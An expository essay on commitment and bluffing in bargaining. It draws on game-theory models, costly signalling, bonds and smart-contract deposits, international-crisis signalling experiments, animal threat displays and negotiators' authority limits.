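In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, both sides announce a demand, and each then privately learns how much it would lose by backing down. A union leader, for instance, may not know whether her members would forgive a retreat until they react. If they would, she is flexible after all, but the employer can't see that. The two sides deadlock when their demands are incompatible and each finds it would lose too much by retreating.

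Crawford found that when prohibitive costs of backing down are possible but unlikely, each side gambles on an extreme demand because the other will probably be able to back down. If commitments are very likely to hold, the two sides can instead settle on compatible demands, since asking for more would almost certainly end in deadlock.

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) reached a bleaker result by adding a small cost of trying to commit. A modest commitment is then pointless, because a bargainer who stays flexible can get the same share for free. The only commitment worth paying for is a claim to the whole $100. Suppose an attempt to make this commitment works 90% of the time, and Ann and Ben split the money evenly if neither is bound. If Ben tries and Ann stays flexible, she gets $50 when he fails and nothing when he succeeds, for an average of $5. If she tries too, she averages $9.50, less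 the small cost. So both try, and 81% of the time both succeed and neither gets anything.

The outcome changes if an attempt is certain to succeed. If Ben is sure to try, Ann then gains nothing by trying too, so she may as well save the cost and let him have everything. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007) found two such outcomes, one for each side taking everything, in *Disagreement and Authority*, an earlier version of this work. There is also a symmetric outcome in which neither side knows whether the other will try, and it usually ends in deadlock.

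Several changes to the rules make deadlock less likely:

- If Ben sees exactly what Ann is trying to commit to before he makes his own attempt, she asks for less, so that he has enough to lose by challenging her.
- If commitments wear off and the two can bargain again, they reach a deal late instead of never, and the shares are more equal.
- If everyone knows in advance what it would cost each side to back down, they generally agree at once, and the side with the higher cost gets more.

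Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* presents a more recent model in which bargainers are penalized for backing down. In this model, bargainers who are familiar with each other may agree immediately, but they may also delay and adjust their demands gradually.

Evidence from real disputes doesn't show which model is right. Miettinen cites a finding by Kiefer (1988) that an American strike's chance of ending in any given week is about the same however long it has lasted. He takes this to support models in which commitments wear off at random. But Abreu and Gul's flexible bargainers also give in at a constant rate, so the strike data are equally consistent with bluffing. Studies of insurance claims have found conflicting evidence on whether disputes become more likely to settle as they go on.

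In the laboratory, people who can really bind themselves demand less than these models predict. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs play an ultimatum game over €12, in which the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing if they failed to agree. When responders could bind themselves in advance to a minimum, a selfish one would be expected to demand €10, but most asked for about half or slightly more. When both sides could commit at the same time, they also tended to choose half, and almost no pairs deadlocked in later rounds. These commitments were free and never failed, so the experiment doesn't test the case in which Ellingsen and Miettinen expect the most trouble.

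Chlaß and Miettinen also describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which responders chose both a minimum and the penalty they would pay for accepting less. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was high enough to be binding, but many responders chose a penalty so low that they would still gain by backing down.

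## Which costs separate a real commitment from a fake?

A listener who can't rely on what an agent says can look at what it has given up or put at risk. The economist Michael Spence worked out in 1973 when such a cost is informative, using the job market as his subject. Suppose the demanding job is worth $20,000 more to Sally than the easy one, so she will claim high ability whether or not she has it. A difficult course would cost her $10,000 in fees and effort if she is able, and $30,000 if she isn't. Only able applicants will take the course, so the employer can trust the certificate. This holds even if the course teaches nothing useful, as Spence assumed.

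A signal of commitment likewise separates bound agents from flexible ones if it is worth its cost only to a bound agent. If it is worth the cost to both, both send it and the listener cannot tell them apart. Biologists have used similar reasoning to explain the displays of fighting animals.

### Burning value

The simplest costly signal is to destroy something valuable in front of the listener. In Chicken, suppose that Ben swerves if Ann convinces him that she is bound, and otherwise keeps going. If Ann is bound, she gets 1 when she convinces him and −10 when she doesn't, so convincing him is worth 11 to her. If she is flexible, she swerves when she fails to convince him and gets −1 instead of 1, so convincing him is worth only 2.

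So if Ben sees Ann burn goods worth 3 units, he can conclude that she is bound, since a flexible driver would lose 3 to gain 2. Any amount above 2 and below 11 works too. Both kinds of driver lose the same amount by burning the goods, unlike the applicants in Spence's example, but a bound driver gains more if Ben believes her.

This is useful to Ann if her steering has already failed, because burning 3 units leaves her with −2 instead of −10. But if her steering works and she is deciding whether to throw the wheel away, she can get −1 by yielding. Throwing the wheel away and burning 3 units gets her −2. Even if she burns only slightly more than 2 units, she ends up slightly worse off than if she had yielded.

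Changing the payoffs doesn't solve the problem. If winning is worth w to Ann and yielding is worth y, a flexible driver would burn up to w − y to convince Ben that she is committed. Ann therefore has to burn more than w − y, which leaves her with less than the y she would get by yielding. This holds as long as the burned goods are worth the same to both kinds of driver. Burning value can then prove a commitment that an agent is already stuck with, but doesn't make it worthwhile to take on a new one.

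The signal also has to reach the listener. *Signaling with Costly Acquisition of Signals* (Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2014) shows that signalling can fail to separate anyone when the listener must give something up to see the signal. Ben has no reason to look if he expects drivers to burn nothing, and unless he looks, Ann has no reason to burn anything.

### Posting a bond

Ann can avoid the waste by arranging to lose something only if she backs down. Suppose she gives goods worth 10 units to an outsider, who will destroy them if she swerves and return them if she doesn't. This binds her, because any penalty above 9 units for swerving makes her prefer to crash.

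Ben no longer needs to know what kind of driver Ann was before, because the bond has committed her. If he swerves, she gets her goods back and has lost nothing by committing. The table compares what she ends up with in each case.

| What Ann does | Ben swerves | Ben keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Stays flexible and sends no signal | +1 | −1 |
| Stays flexible and burns 3 | −2 | −4 |
| Is bound and burns 3 | −2 | −13 |
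| Posts a bond of 5 | +1 | −6 |
| Posts a bond of 10 | +1 | −10 |

A bond of 5 doesn't bind a flexible Ann, who would rather lose it than crash. It does make bluffing risky. Suppose that Ben always keeps going against drivers who post nothing, and keeps going with probability q against those who post 5. Compared with yielding, a bluffer gains an average of

2(1 − q) − 5q,

which is positive only if q is less than 2/7, or about 29%. A driver who has already lost her steering can post the same bond for free, since she will never back down. So Ben can scare off the bluffers with a fairly small bond, but only if he keeps testing people who post it. Each time he tests a driver who is really bound, they crash.

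A bond large enough to bind Ann has the same danger as throwing away the wheel, since Ben may not have noticed it or may have posted one himself. Posting the bond beats yielding only if the chance that Ben keeps going anyway is below 2/11, the same threshold he faced when he had only her word. Burning value doesn't add to this risk, because a flexible driver who has burned 3 units can still swerve.

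### How to fake a bond

Suppose Ben sees that Ann has handed over 12 units. He needs to know how much worse off she would be if she swerved, which may be much less than 12. If the holder has secretly agreed to give back 4 units whatever happens, she risks only 8 and is flexible again. Any secret refund of more than 3 units would have the same effect. The house buyer's brother-in-law had agreed to cancel the whole $5,000 bet, but cancelling part of it could have been enough.

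The refund can take several forms. The deposit may come with a cancellation clause that Ben hasn't read. The escrow holder, the outsider who keeps the deposit until the result is known, may be Ann's friend or employee. Ann may also have chosen a penalty that hurts her less than it appears to, such as a forfeit to a charity she already planned to support.

Side payments are harder to detect. Suppose an honest escrow holder destroys all 12 units when Ann swerves, and a sponsor then pays her 4 in compensation. Ben could inspect the deposit, read the agreement and interview the holder without finding anything wrong. He would have to know about everyone who might want to help Ann. A sponsor can also compensate Ann for burned goods, but at least no holder can return them to her.

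### Deposits held by software

Software agents can post bonds through smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that can hold money and pay it out according to fixed rules. For example, a purchasing agent could lock $5,000 in a contract that destroys the money if the agent pays more than $16,000 for an item before the end of the month, and otherwise returns it. The seller can look up the balance and the rules, and doesn't have to trust a human escrow holder.

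The blockchain Ethereum uses deposits in much the same way to discipline the people who run it. They lock up some of its currency and lose part of it if they sign two conflicting versions of the record. This works well because the two signatures are enough to prove the violation, and the software has access to both.

A purchase is harder to police because the contract can register a payment that goes through it, but not a bank transfer or a payment from another account with the same owner. If the penalty depends on events outside the blockchain, someone has to report them, and the agent may control or bribe that person. Even if the code has no hidden exit and the smart contract replaces an escrow holder who might favor the agent, the owner can still reimburse the agent from elsewhere.

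The penalty also has to matter to whatever is making the decision. A person will usually care about losing $5,000. An AI agent with instructions to get the item at any price may pay the $5,000 as one more expense, and the seller can't learn those instructions by reading the contract.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

States face the same choice between burning value and posting a bond. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, calls these "sinking costs" and "tying hands". A leader sinks costs by spending money in advance, for example on mobilising troops. He ties his hands by creating a penalty he will suffer only if he backs down, for example by making a public threat that voters would punish him for abandoning. Political scientists call that penalty an audience cost. Martin (2010) says in *International Institutions* that Fearon's distinction helped separate signalling from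 commitment, which writers on international relations had often confused.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, meaning that they never create the cost and then give way when challenged. On average they do better by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. The Chicken figures show why both can be true, since a bond does Ann no harm if Ben yields but makes her crash if he doesn't.

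Military moves such as mobilising troops usually cost money whatever happens, but they also make fighting more attractive by improving the chance of winning. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, modelled moves that do both and found that bluffing then becomes possible. An opponent who sees an expensive mobilisation therefore can't be sure that the other side will fight.

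Pure burning seems to be very rare. In *Do States Really Sink Costs to Signal Resolve?*, Altman and Quek (2024) reviewed the examples in the mainstream literature and found almost no clear-cut cases. They argue that states prefer to use the money to improve their chances in a war or to cover some of its costs in advance. This is to be expected, because a state that wastes enough to prove its resolve may waste as much as it hoped to win.

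*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two types of cost to Fearon's. "Installment costs" are fixed costs that fall due later, such as the upkeep of an overseas base. "Reducible costs" are costs that a state incurs now but can offset by carrying out its threat. For example, when President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba in October 1962, he evacuated the families of American personnel at the Guantánamo naval base. The evacuation would reduce losses in a war, but had little value if he meant to back down.

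Quek adds that Soviet military intelligence reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties, shortly before Khrushchev wrote to propose a settlement. The same intelligence included a higher alert level for American forces and a journalist's leak that an attack on Cuba was close, so it is hard to say how much the hospital order mattered. A bluffer could also evacuate some families and issue an order to hospitals. By the separating condition, such steps are strong evidence only if a bluffer would lose more by taking them than it would gain from a successful bluff.

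### Do listeners draw the right conclusion?

Even a signal that meets the condition is useless if the receiver doesn't understand it. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, found a gap between what senders meant and how receivers responded. His doctoral thesis describes two experiments on this question, one online and one with MIT students in a laboratory.

*Rationalist Causes of War* (Quek, 2013) describes a game in which a sender threatens to fight over a prize and a receiver decides whether to stay out or confront him. On average, half of the senders are resolved and certain to fight, while the rest are unresolved and certain not to. Each sender can make the threat for free or pay 2 points to make it. Before that cost, a resolved sender gets 10 points if the receiver stays out and 4 if she confronts him, so persuading her to stay out is worth 6. An unresolved sender gets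 3 or 2, so persuading her is worth only 1. Because 2 is between 1 and 6, the cost meets the separating condition, and in theory every resolved sender should pay it and no unresolved sender should.

Resolved senders paid more often than unresolved ones, but the difference was much smaller than predicted. Online, 30% of resolved senders paid, compared with 11% of unresolved ones. In the laboratory, the figures were 49% and 10%.

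Receivers were not significantly more likely to stay out when the sender had paid to make the threat, which was a mistake. A receiver got 6 points for staying out, 2 for confronting a resolved sender and 10 for confronting an unresolved one. In the laboratory, 82% of the costly threats came from resolved senders, so confronting a sender who had paid was worth about 3.4 points on average, less than staying out. Confronting a sender who had made a free threat was worth about 7, yet 56% of the receivers who got a free threat stayed out. Since receivers ignored the cost, the resolved senders who paid it wasted their points.

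The size of the cost may explain part of this. In December 2017 Quek presented 1,707 American adults with a territorial dispute in which Country X threatens war. Each participant read about one type of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly", and then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out its threat. The average ratings were as follows.

| Type of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
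|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk: X has already paid and can't recover it | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands: X pays only if it backs down | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment: X will pay over time whatever it does | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible: X has paid but recovers it by carrying out the threat | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For the first three types, a cost of 2 was no more convincing than no cost. Ratings even fell slightly, which fits Fearon's suggestion that a half-hearted signal might reveal a lack of resolve, but the fall was not statistically significant. High sunk costs and tied hands did raise the ratings, while the rise for installment costs was too small to rule out chance. The separating condition would produce a jump between 2 and 10 if bluffing were worthwhile at the smaller cost but not at the larger. But nobody told the participants what the territory was worth, so they couldn't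 work out at what cost bluffing would stop being worthwhile. They may simply have thought that 2 was a small amount, as the receivers in the earlier experiments may have.

Quek concludes that reducible costs are unusual because even small ones make a threat more credible. The ratings support a weaker conclusion. If its opponent stands firm, a country with reducible costs of 10 is exactly 10 units worse off backing down than carrying out the threat, and the same is true of a country with tied-hands costs of 10. Participants rated the two almost equally at that level (4.95 and 4.91) and at a cost of 2 (4.04 and 4.18). The large difference was at zero, where neither country had anything at stake and only the wording differed. Much of the apparent advantage of reducible costs therefore comes from the low rating of the reducible-cost threat at zero.

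Other experiments have found listeners more responsive. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018), both of Fearon's signals made a country seem more resolved to decision makers from the Israeli parliament and to the public. The decision makers varied a good deal in how credible they found the signals, depending on their general outlook on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience.

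Audience costs are a harder test because the listener has to imagine how people in another country would react. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, asked 1,404 Americans about a country that objects to a nearby US military base. In some versions, its leader threatens to remove the base by force and then does nothing. In others, he makes no threat. Participants were 28.6 percentage points less likely to think his own people would approve of him after the empty threat. They expected about the same penalty for a dictator as for an elected leader.

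The threat also raised the share of participants who thought an attack was likely, by 22 to 24 points. Some of this rise may be due to the words alone, since the comparison was with no threat at all. Historical studies are less favorable to the theory. Takei and colleagues cite work suggesting that Khrushchev paid little attention to American domestic politics during the Cuban crisis. They also point out that such cases are a biased sample, because if backing down would obviously do a leader great harm, his opponent may give way before there is a crisis to study.

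Listeners can also make the opposite mistake and trust effort that doesn't distinguish sincere promisers from bluffers. *Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley, 2024) describes an experiment in which some promises took more effort to send than others. Recipients trusted the laborious promises more often, but their senders were not significantly more trustworthy. When asked directly, recipients didn't believe that these promises were more reliable. A bluffer can therefore gain the trust of such listeners just by appearing to have made an effort.

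## What do animal fights show about bluffing?

Animals, like people, can't always tell whether a rival's threat is real. They settle most disputes over food, mates and territory by displaying instead of fighting. Van Staaden, Searcy and Hanlon (2011) explain in *Signaling Aggression* that opponents use these displays to judge how well the other animal can fight and how willing it is to escalate. An animal could gain by exaggerating either, but fighting ability is often harder to fake. For example, a small toad can't make itself large, but it can act as if it will never leave.

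A claim to be bound is more like a show of willingness to fight than a show of fighting ability, because it concerns what an agent will do. Biologists call exaggerating either one a bluff, without assuming that the animal means to deceive. A bluff spreads if animals that make it leave more offspring than animals that don't.

### Why announcing persistence should not work

*The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (Maynard Smith, 1974) studies contests in which neither animal gets hurt and the one that displays for longer wins. A longer contest leaves both animals worse off, including the winner. This model became known as the war of attrition.

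Suppose winning the prize benefits an animal as much as ten minutes of displaying harms it. If every animal stayed for four minutes, one that stayed for five would always win. If every animal stayed for twenty, one that left at once would do better than the rest. No fixed time is stable, so animals have to be unpredictable. In the stable outcome, an animal has about a 10% chance of leaving in any given minute, however long it has already stayed. The average contest lasts five minutes, so on average the winner gains half the prize's value overall and the loser ends up worse off by the same amount. A long stay isn't evidence of stubbornness here, as it is in the bargaining model of Abreu and Gul, because this model has no stubborn animals.

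If animals could settle a contest by announcing how long they would stay, each would do best "to announce that one will go on for ever", so opponents would have no reason to listen to such announcements.

Maynard Smith also considered an animal that announces how long it will stay and can't change that time, which is a real commitment. Such truthful announcements don't spread either. The opponent ignores any announcement above ten minutes and outlasts any announcement below ten. An animal that commits to six minutes always loses and wastes the six minutes. One that commits to fifteen only breaks even on average, because its opponent sometimes stays longer and often takes several minutes to leave.

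This second argument depends on the opponent ignoring announcements. But by the same calculation, an animal that ignores a true announcement of fifteen minutes loses about 5.5 units on average, when it could have left at once and lost nothing. Ignoring true announcements is harmless only while they are rare.

Maynard Smith expected animals to display at a constant intensity that did not reveal when they would stop. He cited a 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish, which found no consistent difference between the behaviour of eventual winners and losers until near the end of a contest.

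### Do threats predict attack?

Many researchers of animal behaviour had thought that a species had several threat displays because each expressed a different likelihood of attack. Peter Caryl compared their data with the predictions of game theory in *Communication By Agonistic Displays* (1979). According to Paton's *The Functional Analysis of Display* (1982), Caryl showed that the evidence that displays differed in this way was ambiguous.

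Paton, whose thesis Caryl supervised, then watched great skuas, large seabirds that breed on Scottish islands. He recorded what each bird did after a display and how its opponent responded. The displays didn't fit consistently on a scale of intention, and he suggested that the skua might really have only one threat display.

However, the review *Threat display in birds* argues that threats do convey how motivated a bird is to fight. For songbirds, van Staaden and colleagues sum up the evidence with the phrase "speak softly and carry a big stick". So although Maynard Smith's argument shows why threats might become worthless, some evidently still carry information.

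### What keeps displays honest

Some displays are honest because a weak animal can't produce them. The calls of large toads and red deer stags reflect their body size, and biologists usually attribute this to anatomy. But Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, mention a rival account by Nur and Hasson, who thought a weak stag could roar like a strong one but would lose more than it gained by doing so.

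A display that any animal can produce needs another safeguard against bluffing. In 1985 the biologist Magnus Enquist published the first rigorous model in which rivals use such displays honestly. Each animal is either strong or weak, and only it knows which. Before fighting, each gives one of two displays, which by convention mean "strong" and "weak". A strong animal attacks at once if its opponent also shows "strong", but gives an opponent that shows "weak" time to leave. A weak animal that pretends to be strong therefore risks immediate attack by a strong opponent.

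Suppose that half the population is strong, that the prize is worth 10, that two weak animals each lose 2 when they fight, and that a weak animal loses 12 if a strong one attacks it. An honest weak animal leaves when it meets a strong one, so it gets nothing. When it meets another honest weak one, they fight, and it gets an average of 5 − 2 = 3. Overall it averages 1.5. A bluffer wins 10 by scaring off honest weak animals but loses 12 when strong ones attack it, so it averages −1 and does worse than an honest weak animal.

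If an attack by a strong animal reduced a bluffer's payoff by only 4, the bluffer would average 3 and honest signalling would break down. The threshold in this example is 7. Számadó (2017) points out in *When honesty and cheating pay off* that the model also requires that a bluffer can't escape once a strong animal attacks, because a bluffer that could always run away in time would risk nothing.

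### Punishing impostors

Other animals may also punish a bluffer. Harris's sparrows have black bibs, and dominant birds have larger ones. Paton describes experiments in which Sievert Rohwer blackened the bibs of low-ranking birds, and other sparrows persecuted them. When Rohwer also gave birds testosterone, so that their behaviour matched their new appearance, they had more success against truly dominant birds. The hormone probably made them more willing to fight, so they weren't simply better impostors.

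Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale did a similar experiment with the paper wasp *Polistes dominulus* in 2004. Among the ten or so queens in a colony, those with more broken, wavy black marks on their faces tend to be larger and higher in rank. According to Science News' *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots*, Tibbetts painted some wasps' faces to make the marks more broken and others' to make them less broken. Both changes led to more conflict with other wasps. Paint that left the natural pattern intact did not, so the paint itself was not the cause.

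Tibbetts later altered wasps' behaviour as well as their faces. Wasps that looked strong but acted weak attracted more aggression. Those that looked weak but acted strong attracted little, but their rivals refused to submit to them. Wasps altered to both look and act stronger had neither problem. This suggests that rivals react to a mismatch between appearance and behaviour and don't need to know a wasp's true strength, so an impostor that can fake both may escape punishment.

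The marks don't work the same way everywhere. Researchers elsewhere found populations of the same species in which faces hardly varied, and wasps in different populations differed in how much they relied on faces to judge a rival. Punishment may keep the signal honest in the populations Tibbetts studied but not in the species as a whole.

### The dispute over the handicap principle

In 1975 Amotz Zahavi offered a more general explanation of honesty. He argued that peahens can trust a peacock's tail because it makes survival harder and so shows that the male could bear the burden. He later extended this "handicap principle" to all animal signals and said that they had to be wasteful to be reliable.

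Many biologists rejected the idea until Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990. In his model, males choose how much to invest in display, and a given display harms a low-quality male more than a high-quality one. In the stable outcome, better males display more and females judge them correctly. Grafen concluded that "only costs enforce honesty" and that Zahavi was right.

Penn and Számadó accept that Grafen's model is logical but deny that it supports the handicap principle. They note that it is almost the same as Spence's model of job applicants. In both, the signal is honest because of what a cheat would lose by sending it, not because it is wasteful. A high-quality male in Grafen's model puts only as much into his display as he needs to attract females. Zahavi suggested in 1977 that the same display might be a greater burden for low-quality males, which Penn and Számadó regard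 as a separate and better theory.

They also argue that Grafen's model doesn't show that honest signals must be costly. He found a positive cost for honest males because he assumed that the worst males incur no cost, which ruled out any outcome in which better males incur none either. Later models showed that honesty is possible without such costs. Honesty is also possible when a signal costs everyone the same but is worth more to an honest sender, as with the goods that Ann burned.

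Both sides therefore agree that lying must not benefit the liar, but they disagree about whether an honest signal must burden the animal that gives it. Penn and Számadó have the better argument. In Enquist's model, a strong animal loses nothing by showing that it is strong, and a weak one is deterred from giving the same signal by what would happen if it did. Grafen's model may still describe a display that takes a lot of energy to grow, such as a set of antlers. But *Threat display in birds* concludes that threats are not handicaps, partly because handicap models predict a single display of varying strength, and most birds studied have several different displays.

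### Mantis shrimps that threaten when they cannot fight

Mantis shrimps of the genus *Gonodactylus* live in cavities and defend them with club-like limbs that can smash prey. Like other crustaceans, they must shed their shells to grow, and for a while afterwards they can't hurt a hard-shelled intruder. Rick Steger and Roy Caldwell reported in 1983 that newly moulted shrimps defend their homes by bluffing. According to a summary by Mykietiak (2009) in *Best Annotated Bibliography 2009*, Steger and Caldwell defined bluffing as misrepresenting fighting ability.

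Eldridge Adams, who also worked with Caldwell, later watched hundreds of confrontations between these shrimps. The University of Rochester reported his conclusion that communication within a species isn't always reliable and that theory gives no reason to expect it to be. Most biologists had thought such bluffing was rare or impossible. An intruder that ignores the threat wins a home if the resident has just moulted, but otherwise risks a blow from a working club. Because the threat usually comes from a shrimp with a hard shell, it can also protect one whose shell is temporarily soft.

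### Fiddler crabs with weak claws

A male fiddler crab has one very large claw, which he waves at rivals and fights with. If he loses it, he grows another of about the same length but with less muscle. In the species that Patricia Backwell and colleagues described in 2000, the new claw never regains its original form, but it still deters rivals from starting a fight.

Lailvaux, Reaney and Backwell (2008), in *Dishonest signalling of fighting ability and multiple performance traits*, measured how hard crabs of another species could pinch. They tested 48 males with original claws and 38 with regrown ones near Darwin, Australia. Original claws pinched harder. A larger claw meant a stronger pinch than the crab's body size alone would predict, but only among original claws.

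They also recorded who won when a male without a burrow challenged a resident.

| Resident's claw | Challenger's claw | Fights won by the resident |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 92 of 98 (94%) |
| Original | Regrown | 38 of 44 (86%) |
| Regrown | Original | 24 of 34 (71%) |

A regrown claw clearly put residents at a disadvantage, but not challengers. This makes sense if a challenger can choose whom to approach and leave when a fight looks dangerous, while a resident has to fight or give up his burrow. The British Ecological Society's *Fiddler Crabs Use Dishonesty to Deter Rivals* reports that only about 7% of the population had dishonest claws, so a challenger who tested residents at random would seldom meet one of these crabs.

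Weak claws were more common in a third species, studied in Japan. Muramatsu and Koga, in *Fighting with an unreliable weapon*, recorded 138 fights among 139 males, and 29 of the males (21%) had regrown claws. Other crabs apparently couldn't identify them, since 42 fights were between a male with a regrown claw and one with an original claw, close to the about 40 expected by chance.

The bluffers were selective, tending to fight smaller opponents and opponents whose large claw was on the opposite side, which makes it harder for the claws to lock together. Fights involving a regrown claw also rarely reached the last and most dangerous stage, in which one crab tries to fling the other. Two of 36 did, compared with 17 of 73 fights between males with original claws, but the overall difference in how far fights went fell just short of statistical significance.

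Males with regrown claws won 15 of their 36 decided fights against males with original claws, and had the longer claw in 13 of those wins. Muramatsu and Koga estimated that a bluffer would win 29% of fights against an opponent with a claw of equal length, and would need a claw about 2 mm longer to have an even chance.

The other males won 21 times, and in nine of those fights they had the shorter claw. In the most extreme case, a crab with a 17 mm original claw beat a crab with a regrown claw of nearly 25 mm. The loser fled just before their claws locked. Muramatsu and Koga call this a counter-bluff tactic, in which males persist against larger opponents as if they suspected a weak claw. But a male who persisted against everyone would also win some of these fights, because bluffers tend to give up when a fight gets serious.

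### How common can bluffs become?

Bluffing isn't always rare. In some populations of fiddler crabs, up to 45% of males have regrown claws, though some of these claws are more of a bluff than others. In some species, they range from nearly as robust as an original to much weaker.

Enquist's model shows how a high rate of bluffing can persist. Suppose the payoffs are the same, but only a third of the animals are strong. If every weak animal is honest, each weak animal averages 2. A lone bluffer meets fewer strong animals than before and averages about 2.7, so bluffing spreads. As it spreads, bluffers meet each other more often. When they do, both back off and each gets the prize half the time, averaging 5 instead of the 10 a bluffer wins from an honest weak animal. Honest weak animals also do worse, because they now give way to bluffers as well as to strong animals.

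The two strategies do equally well, each averaging 1, when half of the weak animals bluff. The population is then one-third strong, one-third weak and honest, and one-third weak and bluffing. Bluffing does better than honesty when it is rarer than this, and worse when it is more common. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

At that point, half of the animals that show "strong" are lying, yet an honest weak animal should still give way. If it stood firm, it would win 10 from a bluffer that ran and lose 12 to a strong animal, for an average of −1. The formula for Ben's decision gives the same answer, since with these payoffs the listener should yield if the threat is more than 45% likely to be real. If fights with strong animals did less harm, honest weak animals would start to test threats and the bluff would lose its value.

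Számadó showed in 2000 that honest and bluffing animals can coexist in this way. But the calculation includes only two strategies for weak animals, and others might do better. For example, a weak animal could bluff and then stand its ground against an opponent that also showed "strong". A strong opponent would attack it anyway, and another bluffer would run, so it would do better than an ordinary bluffer.

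Helgesen and colleagues made a broader version of this objection. An earlier simulation by Szalai and Számadó had included only eight of the full game's 324 possible strategies. When Helgesen and colleagues allowed all 324, no stable mixture of honesty and bluffing evolved. They said there was still no working model of threats that are sometimes false.

Számadó's 2017 study repeated the simulations with the full set of strategies. Both honest populations and mixtures with bluffers evolved readily, but more often when the population began with a few strategies than with a random assortment. The amount of fitness lost in fighting also made a large difference. So bluffing can persist in theory even when many other strategies are possible, but it doesn't arise from every starting point.

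The shrimps, crabs and wasps misrepresent their fighting ability, which a researcher can check by measuring a claw or repainting a face. Bluffs about willingness to fight are harder to identify, because an animal that threatens and then leaves may have meant the threat and changed its mind. The best evidence comes from individuals that behave consistently over time. Számadó cites work by Akçay and colleagues, who found that some less aggressive animals regularly threaten more than their later behaviour justifies, while some of the most aggressive threaten less.

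## Can anyone check the claim "I have no authority to concede more"?

A negotiator acting for someone else can refuse to give way without seeming stubborn by saying that the decision isn't hers. This is an authority limit, a claim that her principal (the person or organisation she acts for) hasn't authorised her to concede more. It shifts the question from what she is willing to do to what she is allowed to do. The claim is hard to check because an outsider has nothing to measure.

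### Why it helps to send someone who cannot say yes

Suppose again that a company sends a purchasing officer to buy the house, this time with orders to pay no more than $16,500. The officer can't pay $17,000 however well the seller argues. The director could, but she isn't in the room, so the seller can't pressure her either. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, which traces the idea to Schelling, describes an agent with irreversible instructions as a commitment device for the player who sent him. Its examples include salespeople, lawyers and athletes' representatives.

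Most instructions can be reversed. The director can change the officer's orders in a short phone call without the seller knowing. The seller hasn't seen the original orders either, so the officer can invent a limit. He can also arrange a real one by asking the director, before the meeting, to authorise $16,500 for today, on the understanding that he will ring her if the seller holds out for more. He can then truthfully say that he has no authority to pay more, but the understanding gives him a hidden exit, like the house buyer's deal with his brother-in-law.

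The formula for Ben's decision shows how sceptical the seller should be. Suppose that he hopes for $18,000 and that the house is worth $16,000 to him if the sale falls through. He should accept the officer's $16,500 only if the chance that the limit is real exceeds

(18,000 − 16,500) / (18,000 − 16,000) = 75%.

The threshold in Chicken was only 18%, because a crash is so much worse than a lost sale. Even a threshold of 75% is too low for the seller if the director would raise the limit to save the deal. The seller would then lose only a few days by holding out, so he would have little reason to give way even if he knew the limit was real.

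### When does a secret contract change the outcome?

Suppose the officer does have a contract that makes him hold out, but the seller can't read it. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, concluded that such a contract can't work as a commitment if two conditions hold. Everyone must know that some contract would solve the usual problems of employing an agent, such as getting him to work hard, and the principal and agent must have the same preferences over income and effort. The stable outcomes, in the sense used for Chicken, are then the same with a secret contract as without one.

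This is because the seller responds to what he expects the contract to say, so secretly rewriting it can't change the price he asks. If he will ask $18,000 anyway, the company does best with an officer who will pay it, because the house is worth $20,000 to it. The company therefore has no reason to give tough orders, so the seller has no reason to expect them.

Katz thought that his conditions would typically fail, and that terms meant only to motivate an agent could then commit him as a side effect. For example, the company might pay its officer a tenth of whatever he saves below $18,000 to make him bargain hard. He would earn nothing by closing at $19,000, so he might not bother to make the deal. A seller who knows that companies often pay their officers this way has some reason to take a refusal seriously. Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, also describe cases in which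 secret delegation benefits the principal. The benefit depends on whether the principal gives the agent incentives or instructions, whether the game can be repeated, and how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement.

In Katz's model the principal always uses an agent, so the other side learns nothing from meeting one. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) lets the principal choose whether to use an agent, and the other side sees that choice but not the contract. In the paper's example, the other side, here called Ben, makes Ann a single offer. He can give her $1 and keep $5, or give her $5 and keep $1. If she refuses, neither gets anything. If Ann plays for herself, she will accept $1, so Ben offers $1.

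Now suppose Ann can hire a lawyer for $2. A tough contract pays the lawyer only if he refuses $1 or accepts $5, while a weak one pays him for accepting either offer. If Ben could read a tough contract, he would offer $5. If he can see the lawyer but not the contract, he has to guess which kind it is. Offering $1 earns Ben $5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough, while offering $5 earns him $1 for certain. He does better by offering $5 if he thinks the contract is more than 80% likely to be tough.

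This game has two kinds of stable outcome. Ann may hire nobody, because Ben would assume that her lawyer had a weak contract, or she may hire a tough lawyer and get $5. Koçkesen and Ok consider the second outcome more plausible. Ann would pay $2 to collect $1 on a weak contract, so hiring a lawyer on those terms would make no sense. If Ben meets a lawyer, he should therefore infer that the contract is tough.

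On this reasoning, a secret contract can commit Ann nearly as well as a public one, but only if she can't rewrite it once the game has begun. If she can, and Ben offers $1 despite the contract, she gains a dollar by telling the lawyer to accept and paying him the same fee. If Ben expects this, he will offer $1 whatever the original contract said. An authority limit that the principal can revise by telephone has the same weakness.

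Real bargainers may not draw the inference anyway. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, ran an ultimatum game in which players could act through delegates. Responders who used a delegate out of the proposer's sight got a smaller share, because proposers thought a delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer. Proposers, who didn't need a commitment device, got a larger share when they used delegates. A delegate who also claimed to have strict orders might have done better for the responder.

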